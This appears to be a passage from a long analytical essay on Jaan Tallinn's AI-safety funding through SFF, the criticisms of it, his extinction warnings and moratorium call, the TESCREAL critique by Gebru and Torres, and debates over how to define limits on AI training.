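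Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender several times, made a broader complaint in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He discussed a 2021 round in which most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He worried that EA was becoming "inherently political and insider-biased", and suspected some applicants of seeking money and power. His criticism was aimed at EA, and he thought SFF was in many ways an unusually virtuous example of how such funding works. SFF invited him back in 2024 and 2025 despite his criticism, and in 2025 he was one of the three people on the freedom track.

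Tallinn has tried to make applicants less dependent on him. In 2025, SFF offered $9.7 million of its recommended grants, about 28%, as pledges to match money from other donors. MIRI could claim most of its grant only by raising matching donations. Tallinn said he wanted applicants to raise money more widely because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested." *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists further grants that other donors could make. Both measures bring in more donors, which makes a sudden withdrawal by Tallinn less damaging. They do less to give others a say in what gets funded, since the new donors follow recommendations from his process.

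### His priorities

Ellen also thought the measures for restraining AI companies on Tallinn's list of grant priorities were too soft. These included labels for AI products, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, committees with a veto, and a global off-switch. Ellen argued that labels would inform the public without slowing anyone down, and that supposedly independent boards at AI companies had repeatedly failed. He feared that companies would cooperate with the more technical schemes and then undermine them. He suggested paying organisers to build coalitions against new data centres, which residents and environmental groups were already resisting.

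Tallinn replied that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. He didn't say whether he agreed with it. Ellen's objection was about which kinds of pressure work, and a newer list could contain the same mistake.

Tallinn's strategy has since moved some way towards Ellen's. In the April 2026 interview with Hsu, he said that talking to legislators to shape laws hadn't got far with the current US administration, so he was now putting more effort into creating popular demand for rules. He also wanted a broader coalition, because the people who had chosen to join AI safety were far from typical. If that is now his strategy, blocking quick grants to advocacy groups, as Habryka describes, works against the aims of SFF's funder.

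They still disagree about how to build the coalition. Ellen would start with whatever already makes people oppose an AI company, such as a local data centre. Tallinn thinks campaigners should state their real concern, in his case extinction, while admitting that the other problems are real. He doubts that solving those problems would prevent extinction. Ellen's approach would probably recruit more people sooner, but Tallinn's supporters would know what they were joining and wouldn't leave once a data centre had moved to another town.

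Tallinn describes his role as trying to catalyse good things, not coordinating them behind the scenes. That fits his lack of power over the companies, but it is less convincing about the nonprofits, because even if he never tells grantees what to do, he helps decide which ones have enough money to operate.

### Shared mistakes

Concentrated funding matters more when donors can't be sure whether they are doing good or harm. Tallinn says this uncertainty comes up repeatedly in SFF's debates. In his 2021 overview, he wrote that possible negative side effects could spoil the expected value of nearly all projects meant to help the long-term future, because such projects rely on several steps of cause and effect. He told Hsu that much of the AI safety community's technical research had helped make AI more capable, and that there is no clear line between safety research and capabilities research.

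Suppose, to use an invented number, that each donor has a 30% chance of backing a line of research that turns out to do harm. If a single donor supplies all the money and backs one line, the whole budget has a 30% chance of doing harm. If ten donors give equal amounts and choose independently, the chance that more than half of the budget does harm is about 5%. The average harm is the same in both cases, but a disaster for the whole field is more likely with a single donor.

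The S-process recovers some of this protection by using many recommenders. How much depends on whether they think independently, and people who read the same forums and meet at the same campus probably share many errors. The rule that one enthusiast is enough protects unusual projects, but it can also fund a project that the other recommenders think is harmful, unless they persuade the enthusiast or Tallinn steps in.

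*AI 2027* is the clearest case of a mistake that Tallinn and the researchers he funds might share. He supported the report and mostly accepts its timing, and a commenter on his 2024 overview said that he had done much to get it started. SFF then made the group behind it the largest recipient of its 2025 round. None of this makes the forecast wrong, and anyone can check its predictions against events. But if its timing is wrong, the error affects both Tallinn's plans and the research he funds.

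### Money from Anthropic's staff

More donors would help, and many may soon appear. The upper estimate reported at Anthropic's flotation was that 2,800 employees each held more than $10 million, which would total at least $28 billion. Giving away 1% of that in a year would provide $280 million, eight times SFF's 2025 total. Most of these employees may prefer other causes, but even a small minority giving to AI safety could make Tallinn much less important.

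Habryka wants to attract such people with his rival platform, which would let donors see which grants their money would fund before they commit it. He told Chen that rich people usually struggle to find anyone they trust to give away their money, and end up relying on someone they already know well. For Anthropic's staff, that person is likely to be a colleague or someone from the same small circle of AI safety advisers, so thousands of new donors may not bring as many independent opinions.

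Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff would weaken Tallinn's personal influence, but their money would come from the same company as most of his, so the field's budget would depend more on Anthropic's share price. Donors could reduce that dependence by selling their shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere. They would find it harder to give up their loyalty to former colleagues, which could matter a good deal to a nonprofit that wants to publish something unflattering about Anthropic.

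## Objections to his extinction warnings and to TESCREAL thinking

Tallinn's investments and grants both follow from his belief that AI could soon kill everyone. Some critics think this belief is mistaken or grew out of an ugly tradition. Others worry more that when rich people keep repeating it, this distracts from harm that AI is already doing, advertises the technology, or leads to laws that suit the biggest companies.

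### From a six-month pause to a moratorium

In its 2023 open letter, FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tallinn told Hsu that society needed time to react to GPT-4. He added that people at FLI had debated the letter and had included the six-month limit partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. By that account, the labs' refusal proved FLI's point. But he gave this explanation three years later, and in 2023 he had complained about the labs' response.

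Tallinn describes FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which set no deadline, as calling for wide support from society and scientists before anyone rushes to build a superintelligence that people would probably lose control of.

In December 2026 he went further, telling the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under human control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said AI's abilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop." He called for a moratorium on training new and more capable models, during which people could keep using existing ones while they prepared to take the next steps more carefully (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction*). He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to block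 the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

News outlets differed in how strongly they stated Tallinn's extinction forecast. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) reports that he expects extinction if governments don't regulate AI. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports only that AI "could" cause it. Both versions are conditional, which people who read only the headlines may miss.

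He had sounded less certain in April. He told Hsu that nobody knows how the future will unfold, and that he wasn't 90% sure of any claim about timing. He avoids giving a probability of catastrophe because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he said that if he stopped working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, we would be "80% doomed or something". One person's retirement rarely changes the world's odds much, so his real estimate is presumably not far below 80%, unless he thinks his own work matters enormously. He offered no calculation for the figure, so a critic can fairly call it an impression.

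### Seven ideologies in one acronym

The broadest attack on this way of thinking comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once wrote for FLI. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they ask why companies are trying to build AGI at all. Their answer is a set of seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. A guide to the paper by Globaia defines them roughly as follows:

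- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988, whose followers see no natural limit to growth, intelligence or lifespan.
- **Singularitarianism:** self-improving AI will soon make change too fast for people to comprehend.
- **Cosmism:** our posthuman descendants should spread through space and remake the universe.
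- **Rationalism:** people can train themselves to reason better, an aim of the community around LessWrong, many of whose members concluded that AI matters most.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can.
- **Longtermism:** so many people could live in the far future that shaping it matters more than almost anything happening today.

The claimed link to eugenics rests mainly on transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised that word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. A second group emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation.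 Its members deny any connection to the old prejudices.

Gebru and Torres doubt that, pointing to a preoccupation with IQ and to statements by leading figures. For example, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of existential risk, included "dysgenic pressures" in a 2002 list of such risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent ones. In a summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

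The other half of the argument concerns utopia, which Torres describes in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* as the hope of an immortal posthuman civilisation spread among the stars, with AGI as the most direct way to reach it. An AGI that turned on its makers would destroy that future, so on this view people who fear AGI and people who are eager for it want much the same thing.

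Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10^58 digital people in computer simulations. Torres told Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, that such numbers distort priorities. An action that helped just one millionth of these people would help 10^52 of them, vastly more than the 1.3 billion who would benefit from ending poverty today. Torres also fears that someone who believed the stakes were this large could justify violence to themselves.

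### Is Tallinn a "TESCREAList"?

In the Truthdig essay, Torres calls Tallinn "a prominent TESCREAList" and gives his early investment in DeepMind as an example of how longtermists helped to create AGI companies. Torres also mentions that he co-founded FLI and the Cambridge centre. Jaiswal reports that the 2024 paper names Tallinn with Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and other current or former billionaires who subscribe to the TESCREAL ideologies or their vision of the future, and who have together put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies. Globaia lists him under Rationalism, as a major funder.

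These critics cite what Tallinn has funded and founded, not anything he has said about eugenics or digital people. The DeepMind example is also weaker than it looks, because he bought shares only after the company's first funding round. Shane Legg, one of its founders, would have been a better example.

In the essay, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. Tallinn easily meets the looser definition. He has funded MIRI and the team that runs LessWrong, and Globaia counts both of the institutes he co-founded as longtermist organisations. Whether he meets the stricter definition depends on what he believes, which his grants alone don't establish.

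In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, but grants that it is useful for pointing out the philosophy behind Silicon Valley's arguments about AI. Torres's own examples give some reason for doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. If both are TESCREALists, the label is a poor guide to what a person wants governments to do. It does identify an assumption both men share with Tallinn, that AI will soon transform everything, which many other people reject.

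Tallinn's views on humanity's successors fit the TESCREAL description badly. An interview published by ZNetwork describes a digital superintelligence that leaves humans far behind as part of the TESCREAL vision, but Tallinn is trying to prevent that outcome. He told Hsu that a fairly well-known AI researcher had told him not to worry because humans are a "disposable species". The researcher has children and, as Tallinn understood it, accepted that they would die too. Tallinn guessed that perhaps 10–15% of the people at the core of some big labs think similarly.

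Tallinn was gentler about Bostrom, whom he calls a friend. Bostrom now seems to worry about whether humanity will meet its responsibility to create something greater than itself, a concern Tallinn thought "mostly misguided". He said human values are the only ones we have, so even a grand future of transcendent beings has to be good by human standards. In his view, anyone who calls a future that people would find horrible "something bigger" is confused. He connected this with growing up in the Soviet Union, which he sees as a dystopia justified by lofty-sounding abstractions, and said he has been a little sceptical of such abstractions since.

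The future he hopes for is also modest by TESCREAL standards. He would like the world to slow down a lot and use the AI tools it already has. He told Hsu that his main worry was that "people will not live very long now." That concern can be justified without counting 10^58 digital people. About eight billion people are alive, so even a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

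Other parts of his record fit the TESCREAL label better. He says Yudkowsky "continues to have my respect" and that he hasn't seen him be completely wrong about anything. He still fondly remembers a 2013 talk in which he suggested, in an idea close to Bostrom's work, that we may be living in a simulation run by a mature civilisation, since the century that produces AI would be an attractive one to simulate. He also objects to replacing people, not to enhancing them, which doesn't rule out transhumanism. He seems to have come out of this movement and kept its forecasts, while rejecting the replacement of humans, one of the outcomes it favours.

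This history doesn't show whether the forecasts are right. Tallinn argues that AI could come to maintain its own infrastructure and stop needing people, and whether that is true depends on machines and economic pressure, not on Huxley's membership in a eugenics society. But the history is relevant to who gets to choose which dangers get priority. A community that has tended to rank people by intelligence may be slow to notice harm to people it doesn't rank highly, and quick to trust its own judgement about everyone's future.

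Tallinn also explains his opponents' beliefs by where they come from. He suggested to Hsu that some people dismiss the danger because their income depends on it, some because they can't imagine a competent machine, and some, including good friends, because they have built a personal brand on being dismissive. He admitted that psychoanalysing people is hard. The point about income could also apply to Tallinn, as an investor in Anthropic.

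Tallinn particularly dislikes the word "doomer", which he called "horrible". He quoted Yudkowsky's retort that if one side are doomers, the other must be an "AI death cult", and suggested "anti-extinctionists" as a better name for his own side. His complaint is fair, because a literal doomer would have given up, whereas he thinks catastrophe is avoidable. But "AI death cult" is no fairer. It might describe the researcher who thought humans disposable, but not Andreessen, who thinks extinction is unlikely rather than acceptable.

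### Harm that AI is already doing

Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of extinction leaves out other problems with AGI. In Jaiswal's summary, they say a system meant to do anything is unsafe by design, because nobody can test it properly without knowing what it should and shouldn't do. They add that building such systems uses enormous resources, and that the environmental damage and the unsafe results both fall hardest on people already badly off. They also object that a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", an early critique of large language models, had responded along similar lines to FLI's pause letter in 2023.

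These criticisms are of companies and a movement, not of Tallinn personally. But the criticism of safety organisations is relevant to him because he led the first funding round of a company that presents itself as one.

Tallinn replies, as he does in his disagreement with Ellen about coalitions, that people should be open about the danger they fear most without dismissing the others. He told Hsu that people in AI safety have argued for years about whether to campaign instead on related issues that the public finds easier to understand, in the hope of a useful side effect, but he opposes doing so.

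This is a better defense against a charge of dishonesty than against one of neglect, because he can truthfully say that present harms matter and still give very little money to address them. SFF's fairness track, for example, directed only about 5% of the money in the 2025 round. That may be the right share if extinction is likely within a few years, but people who have lost a job or a benefit because of a faulty AI system had no say in how the money was divided.

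Tallinn has a better case on public attention. He told Hsu that most people who are uneasy about AI worry about their jobs and the shape of society, not extinction. If so, the extinction warnings haven't distracted the public from present harms. They may still have distracted donors and officials, who are fewer and easier for a billionaire to reach.

In the same interview, Tallinn said the war in Iran was disrupting the construction of data centres in the Middle East, and that this was "great news" from the perspective of AI safety. He meant the delay to the data centres, not the war, and he limited the remark to that one perspective. Still, the remark shows why critics worry. Torres argues that people who concentrate on extinction come to see lesser catastrophes as trivial.

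In practice, the two sides want some of the same things. Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead build well-defined systems for particular purposes. Tallinn's moratorium would stop the training runs they object to, but he would leave alone the models already in use, which are the ones causing the harm they describe.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

According to Daily Baltic's report on the BBC interview, some critics think AI executives predict disaster to publicize their products. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) praises a book of the same name for cutting through both AI hype and "doomerism", because both distract from AI's role in discrimination.

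Tallinn isn't an AI executive. He began warning about AI in 2009, before DeepMind or Anthropic existed, so a wish to promote his shares in those companies can't explain why he first became concerned.

He also accepts part of the objection when it is applied to company leaders. He told Hsu that a leader might acknowledge existential risk because it is true, or because doing so makes the leader more credible to staff who already believe it. He thinks leaders who dismiss the risk find it harder to recruit talented people, and he took the billions that Mark Zuckerberg has spent on AI researchers as some evidence of that. He is fairly sure that many leaders are sincere, but he thinks outsiders should keep some doubt about their reasons.

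Warning of extinction can be good for business even when the speaker is sincere. Tallinn likes public demonstrations of what AI can do, and considers the AI agent OpenClaw a net benefit because it shows people existing abilities that would otherwise go unseen. But demonstrations that alarm ministers may also impress customers. After Anthropic held back Mythos, people outside the United States contacted Tallinn to ask about it, which he took as a sign that the world was becoming more serious about the danger. The same interest might also have helped Anthropic's sales.

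Tallinn's call for a moratorium is harder to explain as a sales pitch. Most of his wealth is in Anthropic, so if a halt on training cut the share price by a third, he would lose at least $2.8 billion on paper. He is also asking for more than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not call for an outright moratorium, according to International Business Times. Tallinn also praised a government for blocking one of Anthropic's models, which someone trying to promote the company would be unlikely to do.

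This doesn't settle the matter. A halt would probably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, because investors mostly pay for future growth, but it might not, since the company could keep selling its existing models, save what it spends on training new ones, and no longer risk being overtaken by a rival. He may also expect governments to refuse, in which case he would lose nothing by calling for a halt. But he has spent years and a good deal of money campaigning for restrictions, which would be strange if he hoped the demand would fail.

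### Rules that protect the largest companies

According to Dina, other critics dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Ordinary regulation can do this through compliance costs. If a law costs $10 million a year to comply with, a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 10% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $100 billion spends 0.01%. A moratorium would protect the leaders more directly, because whoever had the best model when it started would keep that position and newcomers could not catch up.

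Tallinn shares the worry about concentrated power. He told Hsu, quoting a friend, that the people who will decide the future of the world could fit in an elevator. But he thinks the companies can't restrain themselves while they are racing, and that the US government is reluctant to restrain them because so much of the country's economic advantage comes from them. He wants the rest of the world, which he calls "asleep at the wheel", to use its bargaining power. A few American companies would find it harder to shape a treaty negotiated by many countries than a law written in Washington.

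That answers who should make the rules better than it answers who would gain from them. His proposed halt would let today's leading companies keep selling their current models, possibly for years, and he is a large shareholder in one of those companies. He could meet the objection by proposing a way to offset this advantage, such as requiring the companies to give competitors access to the leading models at a fair price. Without such a measure, critics can reasonably object to the terms of the moratorium even if they accept that the danger is real.

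The companies are also helping to decide what a limit would measure. Dina reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, based partly on how well a raw model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that a cap on this measure alone would not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. He added that labs could make the measure look worse without weakening the model. They would also have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier.

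Kaplan may well be right, but he works for a company that the limit would bind. A limit on computing power, which Tallinn favoured in 2023, has a similar problem. An Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. A complete halt would not require choosing a number, but somebody would still have to decide whether further reinforcement learning on an existing model counts as training a new one. If it doesn't, the companies that own the strongest models could keep improving them while everyone else waited.
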